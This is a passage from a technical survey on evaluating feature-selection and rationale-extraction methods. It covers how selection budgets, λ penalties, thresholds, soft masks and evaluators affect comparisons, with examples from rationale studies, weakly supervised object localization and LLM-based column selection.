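The second term rewards keeping neighbouring words, and the third makes the solution smooth enough to backpropagate through. The budget B is an upper limit on how much the mask can keep, so a mask may keep less.

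*ParaDeAl* (Deng and Mazumder, 2026) fits a linear regression with at most k nonzero coefficients, minimising the squared error plus L1 and L2 penalties. Each step moves the coefficients down the gradient, applies soft thresholding and then sets all but the k largest to zero. When the set of selected columns stops changing, a second stage refits the coefficients on those columns alone. The result is approximate, because finding the best k columns exactly is very slow on large problems.

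In the lasso, λ controls both how many features are selected and how much their coefficients shrink, whereas a hard limit of k features controls only the number selected. In the earlier example, the unpenalised coefficients were 3.0, 2.2, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3. The lasso needs a λ of at least 1.2 to select only two features, and at 1.2 it shrinks their coefficients to 1.8 and 1.0. With k = 2 and no L1 penalty, the same two features keep their coefficients of 3.0 and 2.2.

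Selector networks can also fix the number of selected features by design, as L2X does. LEX, the framework of Senetaire and colleagues, accepts either an L1 penalty or a fixed selection rate. For images, Fong and colleagues' extremal perturbations fix the mask's area. Their method sorts the mask's values and penalises their squared distance from a sorted list of zeros and ones whose share of ones matches the chosen area. This sets the area and pushes each value towards 0 or 1.

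### Sizes that no λ can reach

The last section described a method that no λ selects. Within a single method, there can also be a number of features that no λ selects, so a search over λ can fail even when training is perfect. Suppose a method's lowest losses with one, two and three features are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. This can happen when the second and third features are useful only together, for example when the label depends on whether they agree. With a penalty of λ per feature, the totals are 1.0 + λ, 0.9 + 2λ and 0.2 + 3λ. Two features beat one only if λ is below 0.1 and beat three only if λ is above 0.7, so no λ selects two. At λ = 0.4, one feature and three features tie at 1.4, while two features total 1.7.

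Some λ can select a given number of features only if the loss at that number is no higher than the straight line between the losses at any smaller number and any larger one. Here the line from 1.0 at one feature to 0.2 at three passes through 0.6 at two, but the loss at two features is 0.9, so no λ selects two. A search for two features would never end, because it would find three features when λ is just below 0.4 and one when λ is just above it. Lagrangian relaxation would keep λ near 0.4 while the number of features jumped between one and three, and the final number would depend on when training stopped.

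There may also be no λ at which the lasso selects exactly k features. In an earlier example, the target was exactly x₁ + x₂, and a third column, x₃, had a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. The lasso keeps only x₃ when λ is between 0.7 and 1.2, and all three columns at any positive λ below 0.7. No positive λ gives two columns, even though x₁ and x₂ together fit the target perfectly. Top-k selection can still return two. At λ = 0.1 the coefficients of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07, so keeping the largest two gives x₁ and x₂.

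A penalty on the distance from the target size can produce the missing size if it applies to each input separately. If the penalty is w × |size − 2|, two features have the lowest total whenever w is above 0.7. Liu and colleagues use this form, since they write their penalty for a single mask. Chang and colleagues compare the average size with the target, which is a weaker condition than matching the size for every input. If every input has the losses given above, a selector could keep one feature for half of the inputs and three for the other half. Its average size would be two, so its penalty would be zero, and its average loss would be 0.6, compared with 0.9 if it kept two features for every input.

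### What counts as the same number

The budget can be a fixed number of features or a percentage of them. A 10% budget keeps 23 words of a 230-word review but two words of a 20-word review. Percentages work badly for short texts. A 2% budget allows SPECTRA less than one word from any sentence shorter than 50 words, and its F1 score (a measure of classification performance with a maximum of 1) on SST was 0.578 at that budget, compared with 0.803 at 20%.

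A budget can apply to each input or to the whole dataset. A method that selects four of eleven columns for each patient may use all eleven across the hospital, and its selector usually has to read the whole row before choosing. A hospital that wants to stop running some tests needs one list of columns for all patients, so a per-patient budget doesn't help it. Two selections of the same size can also differ in cost, since one column may be a patient's age and another an MRI scan. *SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) defines the general problem with a cost for each feature and a limit on the total cost, but its benchmark counts features because a count is simpler and more common.

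The unit being selected also affects whether a comparison is fair. In the handwritten-digit experiment with L2X, four patches out of 49 cover 64 pixels out of 784, about 8% of the image. There are 211,876 ways to choose four patches and roughly 10⁹⁵ ways to choose 64 separate pixels, so a method that selects pixels can place them much more precisely. It can also spread them over the image, and even an evenly spaced grid of pixels supports good predictions. With text, a fifth of the sentences can easily contain a third of the words. When methods select different units, evaluators should convert the choices to one unit before scoring, for example by averaging pixel scores over each patch.

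Even when methods select the same number of words, requiring those words to be consecutive can change the result. Guerreiro and Martins took the scores from an older rationale extractor and selected either the k highest-scoring words anywhere in the text or the k consecutive words with the highest total score. Selecting words anywhere gave a higher F1 score than selecting consecutive ones on IMDB (0.84 against 0.65) and AgNews (0.92 against 0.86). But on the beer reviews, consecutive words overlapped better with the evidence marked by human annotators (0.35 against 0.19), who had marked whole sentences. If one method has to select consecutive words and another doesn't, equal counts won't make the comparison fair.

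### Forcing a fixed number on a method that varies it

Methods such as INVASE and HardKuma keep more features for some inputs than for others, and a fixed k prevents this. In one of the synthetic datasets that Jethani and colleagues used, three columns determine the label for half of the inputs and five for the other half. A perfect ranking cut off at k = 4 includes one irrelevant column for each input in the first half and omits one relevant column for each input in the second. It finds 87.5% of the relevant columns, and 12.5% of its selections are irrelevant. A perfect method that can vary the number of columns by input also selects four on average, but it makes neither mistake.

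Forcing a method to select a fixed number of features can greatly reduce its performance. HardKuma performed poorly when Guerreiro and Martins made it keep a fixed number of words at test time, whether scattered or consecutive. They call its own selection rule critical to good performance. A poor score at fixed k may therefore result from the fixed size rather than from selecting the wrong features.

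Paranjape and colleagues nevertheless defend a fixed budget for each text. A selector gives every sentence a probability, and some earlier methods drew their test masks at random from those probabilities, which made comparisons noisy. The probabilities may also be too high or too low overall even when they rank the sentences correctly, so rescaling them can improve the results without improving the ranking. Keeping the same share of sentences for every method tests only the ranking. A fixed budget also suits applications with a real limit, such as a screen with room for ten words, and it prevents the size of a mask from revealing the label, a problem covered in a later section.

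These are good reasons for a fixed k when the question is which method ranks features best. They are less convincing when the user has no fixed limit, because choosing how many features to select for each input is then part of the task. An experimenter can test each method twice, once with exactly k features per input and once with a number that can vary between inputs but averages k. If a method does much better in the second test, varying the number of features improves its results.

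### Why one budget is not enough

Two methods can change places as the budget grows. In this invented example, accuracy depends on the number of features kept.

| | 5 features | 10 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 71% | 80% | 84% |
| Method B | 66% | 80% | 88% |

Method A beats method B by five points with five selected features, the two tie with ten, and B wins by four points with twenty. Perhaps A finds the best few features quickly, while B is better at finding features that complement each other. A paper that tested only one feature count could correctly report any of these three results, depending on the count it used.

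To avoid choosing a single number of features, papers sometimes report the area under the curve of accuracy against number of features. If straight lines connect the points, the average height of the curve between five and twenty features is 79.8% for A and 80.3% for B, so B appears slightly better. On a logarithmic axis, where going from five to ten counts as much as going from ten to twenty, the averages are 78.8% and 78.5%, so A appears slightly better. The ranking therefore depends on the scale of the axis. The area also doesn't show that the curves cross at ten features, so a reader who can use only five features needs to see the curve.

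The curve also shows at which budgets we can distinguish between methods. Guerreiro and Martins ran SPECTRA at five budgets, with one random seed for each. The table gives SPECTRA's F1 scores as percentages and the average score of a predictor that uses the full text.

| Budget | SST | AgNews | IMDB | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 57.8 | 87.0 | 89.1 | 87.5 |
| 5% | 72.6 | 90.3 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
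| 10% | 79.9 | 91.5 | 89.1 | 89.0 |
| 15% | 79.8 | 91.6 | 89.3 | 90.6 |
| 20% | 80.3 | 91.8 | 89.1 | 89.5 |
| Full text | 83 | 93 | 90 | 87 |

On IMDB, 2% of the words did about as well as the full review, so prediction scores at 20% reveal little about which method selects better words. SST is more informative at small budgets, where the score rises steeply.

The slope also determines how closely the sizes have to match. Between 5% and 10% on SST, each extra percentage point of budget added about 1.5 points of F1. If the experimenter accepts any size within two points of the target, one method's selection could be four points larger than another's, which alone could add almost six points of F1. Between 10% and 20% on AgNews, the same mismatch would add about a tenth of a point. A sensible tolerance keeps the effect of the mismatch small compared with the difference between the methods. If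 that is impossible, the experimenter can measure each method just below and just above the target and interpolate.

### Matching within a tolerance in rationale studies

Chang and colleagues compared their method, CAR, with two others on reviews of Amazon products, beers and hotels. They scored each selection by its overlap with evidence marked by annotators in the beer and hotel reviews and by a simple rule in the Amazon reviews. Precision is the share of the selected words that are in the marked evidence, recall is the share of the marked evidence that the method selected, and F1 combines the two. The number of selected words affects F1, as it does retained performance, because a method that selects more words at the same precision has a higher recall.

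Each method had three hyperparameters with five candidate values each. Following an earlier rationale study, Chang and colleagues kept the runs whose selection rate was within two percentage points of the target, which was 20% for Amazon and 10% for the other datasets, and reported the best test result among them. This is better than ignoring how many features each method selects, but it has two weaknesses.

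Methods that fall within the same band around a target can still select quite different numbers of words. At a target of 10%, a method that keeps 12% of the words selects 50% more than one that keeps 8%. The actual differences were smaller but still affected the results. On the electronics reviews, CAR kept 21.2% of the words and had an F1 of 46.4, while a baseline that explains an already trained classifier kept 18.6% and had an F1 of 38.8. If the baseline had kept 21.2% at the same precision, its F1 would have been about 42.4. The difference in size could therefore account for up to 3.6 of the 7.6 points between them. The true share is probably smaller, since precision tends to fall as a method selects more words.

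The other weakness is choosing the best run by its test result. The best of several noisy results is too high on average, and the excess grows with the number of runs a method has inside the band. If equally good runs vary with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five is about 2.3 points above their average and the best of twenty about 3.7 points above it. A method with twenty runs in the band would therefore gain 1.4 points over a method with five, without selecting better words. Chang and colleagues explain that they had too few annotated reviews to set some aside for tuning. But their validation reviews had sentiment labels, so they could have chosen the run inside the band with the highest accuracy on those reviews for each method. They could also have reported the average of all the runs in the band.

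Their study also compares the methods without matching the number of selected words. CAR and the baseline can select counterfactual rationales, which are words that support the wrong label. The size rule applied only to rationales for the true label, so the counterfactual ones differed greatly in length. On book reviews, the baseline kept 27.9% of the words and CAR kept 15.2%. The baseline had a higher F1 (47.4 against 31.5), but CAR had slightly higher precision (72.2% against 70.2%). If CAR had kept 27.9% of the words at the same precision, its F1 would have been about 49. Its precision would probably have fallen, so the published scores don't show which method was better. Chang and colleagues say that they could not control these sizes and that the baseline's extra text raised its recall.

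Later studies of rationale extraction often report results at three levels, with about 10%, 20% and 30% of the words selected. Comparing methods at each level can reveal that one does better with small selections and another with large ones. F1 scores from different levels are not comparable, however, so they can't be used to find the best selection size. If annotators marked 15% of a text, a perfect selection of 10% has an F1 of 0.80, and a selection of 30% that includes every marked word has an F1 of 0.67.

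### Matched budgets in two recent benchmarks

Schäfer and colleagues tested 15 selection methods on 71 real tables, with a single set of columns for each table. They used five budgets per table, all rounded up to whole numbers. For a table with p columns, the budgets are one-sixth, two-sixths and so on up to five-sixths of p if p is at most 100, and p^(1/6), p^(2/6) and so on up to p^(5/6) if p is larger. A table with 60 columns has budgets of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and a table with 10,000 columns has budgets of 5, 22, 100, 465 and 2,155. The budgets drop abruptly above 100 columns, from a range of 17 to 84 for a table with 100 columns to a range of 3 to 47 for a table with 101. Averages over tables of different widths therefore mix quite different selection rates.

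Five prediction models then used each selection, with three random seeds, for 79,875 runs in total. If a method exceeded its budget or its one-hour time limit, the benchmark could substitute a random selection. This keeps the number of selected features equal, but a slow method's score may partly reflect random choices, so the number of substitutions should appear next to the score.

Schäfer and colleagues summarise predictive performance with Elo ratings, a system from chess that rates players by whom they beat. One method beats another when it does better on the same table with the same budget and prediction model, so no method can gain by selecting more columns. Random forests, single decision trees, the lasso and the closely related elastic net had the best predictive performance. But a single rating pools all five budgets, so it hides crossings just as an area does. Methods A and B from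 the invented example would each win once and tie once, which would make them look equally good at every size.

Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, studied whether language models can select columns from their names and summary statistics. They compared the models with statistical selectors on six held-out tables, using the same type of predictor throughout. In the main benchmark, the selectors kept very different numbers of columns. The 7-billion-parameter models kept 30% to 33%, a 70-billion-parameter model kept 61%, and the statistical methods kept 38% to 67%. The statistical methods led to better predictions, but they mostly kept more columns. They also used the whole dataset to select columns, including the rows later used for evaluation.

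Memar and colleagues therefore added a control in which three statistical methods saw only the training rows and kept the top third of the columns. This matched the average selection rate of a small language model they had adapted to the task with reinforcement learning. The table shows the average AUROC on three classification datasets and the average R², the share of variance explained, on three regression datasets.

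| Selector | Columns kept, main / control | AUROC, main / control | R², main / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost importance | 49% / 33% | 0.897 / 0.890 | 0.689 / 0.646 |
| mRMR | 49% / 33% | 0.889 / 0.872 | 0.692 / 0.663 |
| Lasso | 67% / 33% | 0.910 / 0.877 | 0.620 / 0.631 |
| Adapted language model | 33% | 0.799 | 0.596 |

The control changed the margins but not the overall conclusion. XGBoost importance, which ranks columns by their usefulness to a set of decision trees, led the language model by 0.098 in AUROC before the control and by 0.091 after it. Its lead in R² fell by nearly half, from 0.093 to 0.050. On one of the six tables, about the progression of Parkinson's disease, XGBoost importance and mRMR (which favours columns that are informative but not redundant) went from slightly ahead of the language model to about 0.03 behind it in R² when fewer features were selected.

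In this control, the statistical methods lost both columns and data, so the fall in their scores does not isolate the effect of having fewer columns. The control also applied the language model's average selection rate to every table instead of matching the number of columns table by table. That average may be slightly too high, because the program kept every column when it could not read a model's answer, which happened with one of the adapted model's 24 answers. If the 33% average includes that answer, the other 23 kept about 30% of the columns. The 70-billion-parameter model had no matched control, so its advantage over the smaller models may come partly from keeping about twice as many columns.

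Memar and colleagues controlled the number of selected columns more strictly in a second experiment, which tested whether the column names matter. They gave an unadapted seven-billion-parameter model the real names, anonymous labels or real names attached to the wrong columns. Changing the names can also change how many columns a model selects, so they required exactly the same number in all three conditions. If an answer had too many columns, they cut the least important ones, and if it had too few, they asked the model again instead of adding columns at random. All 72 answers reached the required number.

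The average R² was 0.556 with the real names, 0.359 with anonymous labels and about 0.395 with misplaced names. The average AUROC rose much less, from 0.759 with anonymous labels to 0.775 with real names. The number of columns can't explain these differences because it was the same for every answer. Most of the gain in R² over anonymous labels came from the Parkinson's table, where it rose from 0.296 to 0.712, so the average is a poor guide to what names would contribute on another table.

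## Choosing the threshold that turns scores into a selection

Top-k selection takes the k highest-scoring features from every input, whereas a threshold, τ, takes every feature that scores at least τ, so the number of features can vary between inputs. This suits photographs, where an object may fill a tenth of the frame or most of it. But two methods seldom score features on the same scale, so the same τ can select far more features for one method than for the other.

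### Why the same τ selects different amounts

Suppose method A gives seven patches of an image the scores 1.00, 0.49, 0.16, 0.09, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. Method B outputs the square roots of these scores: 1.00, 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.10. The two methods rank the patches identically, so top-k selection returns the same patches for both. At τ = 0.2, however, A selects two patches and B selects five. If the object covers five patches, B looks much better, although its scores contain no more information than A's.

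Normalisation also changes the selection. Raw scores vary greatly between images, so researchers usually rescale each image's scores before applying τ. Max normalisation divides every score by the highest one. Min-max normalisation first subtracts the lowest score, so the results run from 0 to 1. In raw scores, the cut-off is τ × max with max normalisation and min + τ × (max − min) with min-max normalisation. The two cut-offs differ by (1 − τ) × min.

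With raw scores from 2 to 10 and τ = 0.2, max normalisation puts the cut-off at 2 and keeps the whole image, while min-max normalisation puts it at 3.6. With raw scores from −5 to 10, the cut-off is 2 under max normalisation and −2 under min-max normalisation, which therefore keeps some patches that count against the class. If one patch's score rises from 10 to 20 and was already the highest, the cut-off under max normalisation rises from 2 to 4, which removes patches scoring between 2 and 4 even though their own scores have not changed.

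### Four threshold rules

| Rule | What it needs | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed τ for every method | No data or labels | Methods whose scores happen to suit that τ |
| τ tuned for each method on validation data | Validation inputs, with annotations if the target is overlap with an object | Methods whose best τ carries over to new data |
| Best τ on the test set | Test annotations, to set τ as well as to score | Methods that do well at one τ, even if a user could not find it |
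| Threshold-free summary | Test annotations, for scoring only | Methods that rank features well over the whole range of thresholds |

A fixed τ takes little compute, but the inventor of a new method can improve its evaluation result just by changing how its scores are spread. Tuning τ for each method removes this advantage if the experimenter tunes for the right target. Overlap with an annotated object is a workable target because it falls when the selection is either too large or too small. Retained performance is a poor target because it tends to rise with the size of the selection, so tuning would lower τ until the method kept almost everything.

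When the evaluation measures retained performance, the experimenter can instead tune τ to reach an agreed selection rate. To keep 10% of the features on average, the experimenter sets τ to the 90th percentile of the method's scores on the validation data. This requires no labels, and methods A and B would again select the same patches. Unlike top-k selection, it still lets a method keep more features for some inputs than for others. The selection rate on the test data may differ from the target, so the experimenter has to measure it too.

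Some rules set τ from each image's own scores and also need no labels. Otsu's method splits the scores into two groups, choosing the split with the least variance within the groups. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) selects the patches that score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the image's mean, which is about 7% of them. Such rules are unaffected by normalisation, but they still depend on the shape of the distribution. If a method scored every patch of an object 1 and every other patch 0, the 1.5-standard-deviation rule would select the whole object when it covered 20% of the image and nothing when it covered 40%.

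The usual threshold-free summary for pixels is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every τ. The object's outline serves as the marked evidence. Replacing every score by its square root leaves the area unchanged, but scaling the scores differently in each image can change it, because each point on the curve applies one τ to all images. Suppose the object scores 1.0 and the background 0.6 in one image, while in another the object's two parts score 1.0 and 0.5 and the background 0.1. The ranking within each image is perfect, but any τ low enough to keep the whole second object also selects the first image's background.

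### Object localization with image-level labels

The choice of threshold had large consequences in weakly supervised object localization, where a classifier learns only from image-level labels such as "duck" and a program must then draw a box around the duck. The standard baseline is class activation mapping (CAM), from 2016. A convolutional classifier computes a grid of features, averages each feature over the grid and takes a weighted sum of the averages for each class. Both steps are linear, so computing the weighted sum at each grid position and then averaging these sums gives the same class score. The sums before averaging form CAM's score map. The program normalises the map, applies the threshold τ and draws the tightest box around the largest connected region. The box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, the area they share divided by the area they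 cover together, is at least 0.5.

CAM tends to highlight an object's most distinctive part, such as the duck's face, so its boxes are often too small. Five later methods were designed to spread the scores over the whole object. HaS hides random patches during training, and CutMix replaces patches with pieces of other images. ACoL and ADL erase the regions that score highest, and SPG trains on foreground masks derived from the network's own activations. Published localization accuracy rose from CAM's 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a photo dataset of 200 bird species, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

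*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) argues that most of this improvement was illusory. The methods used different thresholds and normalisations. For example, CAM used max normalisation with τ = 0.2, while CutMix used τ = 0.15, with max normalisation in its paper and min-max in its code. In the duck example, HaS and ACoL spread the scores over more of the body than CAM did, which enlarges the box at a fixed τ. With the best τ for each method, the boxes were about equally good.

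The methods had also used different amounts of hidden supervision. Tuning τ or an erasing rate for localization requires some knowledge of where the objects are. Hide-and-Seek (HaS) chose τ by "observing a few qualitative results", and other papers compared settings on the test set.

Choe and colleagues therefore gave every method the same annotated validation images, with ten per class for ImageNet, about five for CUB and 25 for OpenImages, a 100-class dataset with object outlines. For every combination of three architectures and three datasets, they trained each method with 30 random hyperparameter settings and kept the one that localized best on the validation images. They drew the settings from the full feasible ranges so that their own expectations of what usually works would not favour any method. The search took about 9,000 GPU hours.

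For ImageNet and CUB, they scored each method by MaxBoxAcc, the share of correct boxes at the τ that maximizes it. For OpenImages, they used the area under the pixel precision-recall curve. The table gives test scores averaged over the three architectures, with the five later methods shown as differences from CAM.

| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
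| HaS | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SPG | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| ADL | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| CutMix | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Trained on the validation annotations | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |
| Centred blob | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |

The best later method, HaS, gained 0.2 points on a mean of 63.8. Even that gain is doubtful, since its differences from CAM on CUB were +5.2, −4.4 and +4.9 with the three architectures. (These scores are not comparable with the earlier 49.4% and 62.3%, which count an image only if the predicted class is also right.)

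The last two rows are included for comparison. A blob in the middle of every image, which involves no learning, scored 52.3. A simple network trained directly on the validation annotations scored 75.7, almost 12 points more than CAM. Anyone with enough annotated images to tune these methods would therefore probably do better to train a network on them. On CUB and OpenImages, one or two annotated images per class were enough to beat CAM, and on ImageNet it took eight to ten.

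Equal tuning budgets are fairer than unequal ones, but they don't treat every method alike. CAM has two hyperparameters and SPG has eight, so 30 random settings cover SPG's possible settings much more thinly than CAM's. On CUB, 43% of ACoL's training runs failed to converge, which would leave about 17 usable runs out of 30. The later methods might have done better with a larger search, although a user limited to 30 runs would have the same problem.

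Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) ran a larger search in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, with at least 180 settings per method and one architecture each for CAM, HaS, ACoL and ADL. When they chose the settings on annotated validation images and took the best τ on the test set, the three later methods beat CAM by 4 to 5 points on CUB. On ImageNet, the differences ranged from −0.4 to +1.2 points. The larger search may explain the gains on CUB, but other training choices may too, since CAM itself scored 70.4% there, compared with 73.2% for the same architecture in 2020.

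A longer journal version of the 2020 study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), changed the measurements. It averaged box accuracy over IoU requirements of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and scored CUB by outlines instead of boxes. It also evaluated each network at the end of training, whereas the conference version had used the checkpoint that localized best. Localization fluctuates early in training, so a peak there may be noise. With these changes, CAM averaged 64.5, and the five later methods scored 0.5 to 3.7 points lower. The network trained on annotations scored 72.3, this time with some of those annotations set aside for validation.

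Despite these results, other methods may still improve on CAM. In *MinMaxCAM*, Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021) added one training term that shrinks the score map and another that enlarges it, and tuned their method on the same validation images. With ResNet-50, one of the architectures from the 2020 study, they report gains over CAM of 2.5 points on ImageNet, 4.8 on CUB and 2.9 on OpenImages. They took CAM's scores from the 2020 study, so differences in training may account for part of the gains.

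### Choosing τ without the test annotations

Computing MaxBoxAcc means trying many thresholds and keeping the one that works best on the annotated test images. Wang and colleagues, who call the metric "threshold-free", used 100 steps between 0 and 1. Murtaza and colleagues object that a user of these methods has no such annotations, so MaxBoxAcc overstates the accuracy the user would get. They also consider it unrealistic to expect annotated validation images.

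Their alternative replaces the human boxes on the validation images with pseudo-boxes generated by a program. They tried three sources. Selective Search merges similar neighbouring regions and needs no training. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, produces a score map for the class name, and Otsu's method turns the map into a box. A region proposal network proposes boxes after training on human boxes from other datasets, so it still depends on annotation, but that annotation already exists. When a source produces several boxes, the protocol keeps those that contain the peak of a classifier's CAM map, then selects the one that the classifier scores highest. The experimenter uses the pseudo-boxes to choose the model and τ, and applies that τ unchanged to the test images.

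The table shows box accuracy on CUB. The model was selected using true validation boxes in the first two columns, and both the model and τ were selected using pseudo-boxes in the last two.

| Method | τ from test boxes | τ from true validation boxes | τ from CLIP pseudo-boxes | τ from Selective Search pseudo-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 70.4% | 69.2% | 68.0% | 22.8% |
| HaS | 75.5% | 74.7% | 73.2% | 22.4% |
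| ACoL | 74.6% | 73.5% | 72.2% | 27.9% |
| ADL | 75.8% | 72.7% | 74.7% | 22.2% |

Choosing τ on the validation images instead of the test images lowered the four methods' results by 0.8 to 3.1 points on CUB, but by only about 0.2 points or less on ImageNet. The drops on CUB moved ADL from first to third. A τ fitted to 5,794 test images can't overfit much, so a likelier cause is that the validation photographs, which come from a separate collection, differ somewhat from the test photographs.

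CLIP's pseudo-boxes worked almost as well as human ones, but Selective Search's worked badly. They had an average IoU of 40% with the true boxes, compared with 69% for CLIP's. For CAM, the poor result came mostly from the choice of τ. The model selected using Selective Search boxes reached 61.2% with the best τ on the test set, but 22.8% with the τ selected using those same boxes. Pseudo-boxes therefore need checking against a few human annotations before use.

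The right way to choose τ depends on the question. Using the best τ on the test set is defensible for testing whether one score map is better than another, because every method gets the same advantage. Choosing τ on validation data shows the results a user would get, including the loss when that threshold doesn't suit the test data.

All these scores measure overlap with human annotation, not retained performance, and the two can disagree. Choe and colleagues give the example of ducks, which people usually photograph on water. Suppose the probability that an image shows a duck is 0.9 given a patch of duck's head, 0.6 given a patch of water and 0.4 given a patch of duck's feet. Any τ low enough to include the feet also includes the water, so no threshold on these probabilities outlines the duck. More generally, a threshold can work only if every part of the object predicts the class at least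 as well as every part of the background. If a classifier does rely on water, a method that selects the water has explained its prediction correctly, but the overlap score counts this as an error.

### Letting the classifier's certainty set the size

P2P, the region-based method of Vandenhirtz and Vogt, sets the mask size separately for each image without using labels. It gradually raises the share of pixels the mask may keep until the classifier gives some class a probability of at least δ. The user chooses δ. The experiments used 0.8 for ImageNet and 0.99 for the other datasets. The next table shows the effect of δ on COCO-10, a set of everyday photographs in ten classes. Localization is the share of the selected pixels that lie on the object.

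| δ | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 21.4% | 82.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.90 | 26.5% | 86.6% | 52.9% |
| 0.95 | 31.3% | 88.2% | 51.2% |
| 0.99 | 41.7% | 89.5% | 47.0% |

A larger δ increases accuracy and lowers localization, so a paper could favour either measure through its choice of δ. Using the same δ doesn't make two methods comparable, because an overconfident classifier reaches 0.99 with fewer pixels than a less confident one. Similarly, a method that assigns higher scores selects more features at the same τ.

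In an ablation, Vandenhirtz and Vogt fixed the share of pixels selected in every image at roughly the average share under the certainty rule. Accuracy fell, which they attribute to P2P no longer being able to reveal more of the difficult images. When they lowered the fixed share to 20%, localization improved, so the regions that P2P selects first are probably the ones most often on the object.

The averages were not matched exactly. The main comparison lists a size of 20% for CIFAR-10, but P2P kept 23.5% of the pixels on average. Raising δ from 0.95 to 0.99 increased the share of pixels P2P kept from 18.0% to 23.5% and its accuracy from 92.1% to 94.5%. Linear interpolation between those points puts P2P's accuracy at about 93% with 20% of the pixels. If the competing methods did keep 20%, B-cos, with an accuracy of 93.8%, would have beaten P2P at that size instead of losing to it by 0.7 points.

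### Soft masks that hide very little

A soft mask scales features down, and a predictor trained with the mask can compensate by using larger weights. Suppose a feature x is always +1 or −1 and the label is its sign. With a mask value of 0.01, the predictor receives +0.01 or −0.01 and can still be right every time. The mask preserves all the information in x even though its L1 norm is only 0.01, close to that of an empty mask. If a binary mask removed x and both labels were equally common, accuracy would fall to 50%.

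The same thing can happen with a whole image. A mask with the value 0.1 everywhere has the same L1 norm as a binary mask that keeps a tenth of the pixels, but it only darkens the picture, while the binary mask removes 90% of it.

Vandenhirtz and Vogt's main criticism of COMET is that dimming may hide a region from a person but has little effect on a classifier. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by inverting COMET's masks, so that the supposedly important pixels were the dimmed ones, and accuracy did not fall. They repeated the test on other datasets, including ImageNet-9, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes.

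| Dataset | Accuracy, COMET | Accuracy, inverted | Localization, COMET | Localization, inverted | Localization, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-10 | 88.4% | 88.0% | 36.4% | 22.7% | 25.5% |
| ImageNet-9 | 94.1% | 94.3% | 63.7% | 24.2% | 38.5% |

The inverted masks highlighted the object less often than random masks did, but accuracy hardly changed, falling by only 1.2 points on the full ImageNet. COMET's accuracy is therefore not evidence that the pixels it highlights are the ones that matter.

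Inversion alone doesn't prove that the information came through the dimmed pixels, because the brighter background may be enough to identify the class. A more direct test, called insertion, starts from a black image, adds pixels in order of importance and measures how often the classifier returns to its original prediction. On COCO-10, COMET's classifier recovered its original prediction only 60% of the time with the top 40% of pixels in place.

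A classifier trained on images with dimmed pixels might also fail on black ones. Vandenhirtz and Vogt reply that blacking out COMET's most important pixels should then change its predictions quickly, and it did not. Their argument is reasonable, but training a new evaluator on black-masked images would test this more directly.

A soft mask can leak information and still rank features well. Vandenhirtz and Vogt also used BAM, a dataset made by pasting objects into unrelated scenes, so that only the object predicts the label. COMET placed 82.9% of its selection on the object, and P2P placed 83.0%. Comparing accuracy with soft masks would not have tested either ranking properly.

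### Binarising and scoring again

An experimenter can measure how much a soft mask's score depends on dimmed features as follows:

1. Average the mask's entries over the validation data. This is the selection rate that the L1 norm implies.
2. Find the τ at which a binary mask keeps that share of the features on average.
3. Pass the features above τ at full strength and remove the others completely.
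4. Score the result with an evaluator trained on binary masks, and do the same for the competing methods.

Matching the average in step 2 is safer than using a τ of 0.5 for every mask. If all of a mask's entries lay between 0.3 and 0.4, a τ of 0.5 would keep none of them, while a τ of 0.3 would keep them all.

In an invented example, a tenth of a mask's entries are near 1 and the rest are near 0.2, so the average is 0.28. Accuracy is 92% with this soft mask but 78% with a binary mask that keeps the top 28% of the features. A competing method that uses binary masks of the same size has an accuracy of 84%. The first method therefore leads by eight points with its soft mask but trails by six when both methods fully hide 72% of the input.

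The evaluator in step 4 matters because one trained only on dimmed images might fail on black regions whatever the mask selected, and this could cause the drop from 92%. If accuracy stays low with an evaluator trained on binary masks, the dimmed features were probably supplying the missing information.

The test also needs an uninformed binary mask of the same size, because a small drop in accuracy would not by itself show that the method had located anything. On ImageNet-9, Vandenhirtz and Vogt found that an evenly spaced 30% of the pixels gave 93.9% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for the whole image. They also tested InfoMask, whose mask entries are either exactly 0 or between 0 and 1. Its accuracy was 94.7%, slightly higher than P2P's, but only 38.6% of its selection lay on the object, almost the same as the 38.5% for a random mask.

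## Measuring how much performance the selected features retain

Once the selections are the same size, the experimenter has to choose an evaluator. Researchers use four kinds, and each measures something different. The table lists how many extra training runs each needs to compare five methods at five budgets with three random seeds.

| Evaluator | Question it answers | Extra training runs | What it favours at equal size |
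|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, frozen | Does this model keep its answer when other values replace the hidden features? | 0 | Methods that chose their features by querying this model with the same replacement |
| New model for each method | Can a model learn the task from this method's selections? | 75 | Methods whose selections follow a pattern that a model can learn |
| Shared evaluator | How well do the selected values predict the target? | 3 | Methods that trained on similar random masks |
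| The method's own predictor | How well do the selector and its predictor work together? | 0 | Methods that train the two together |

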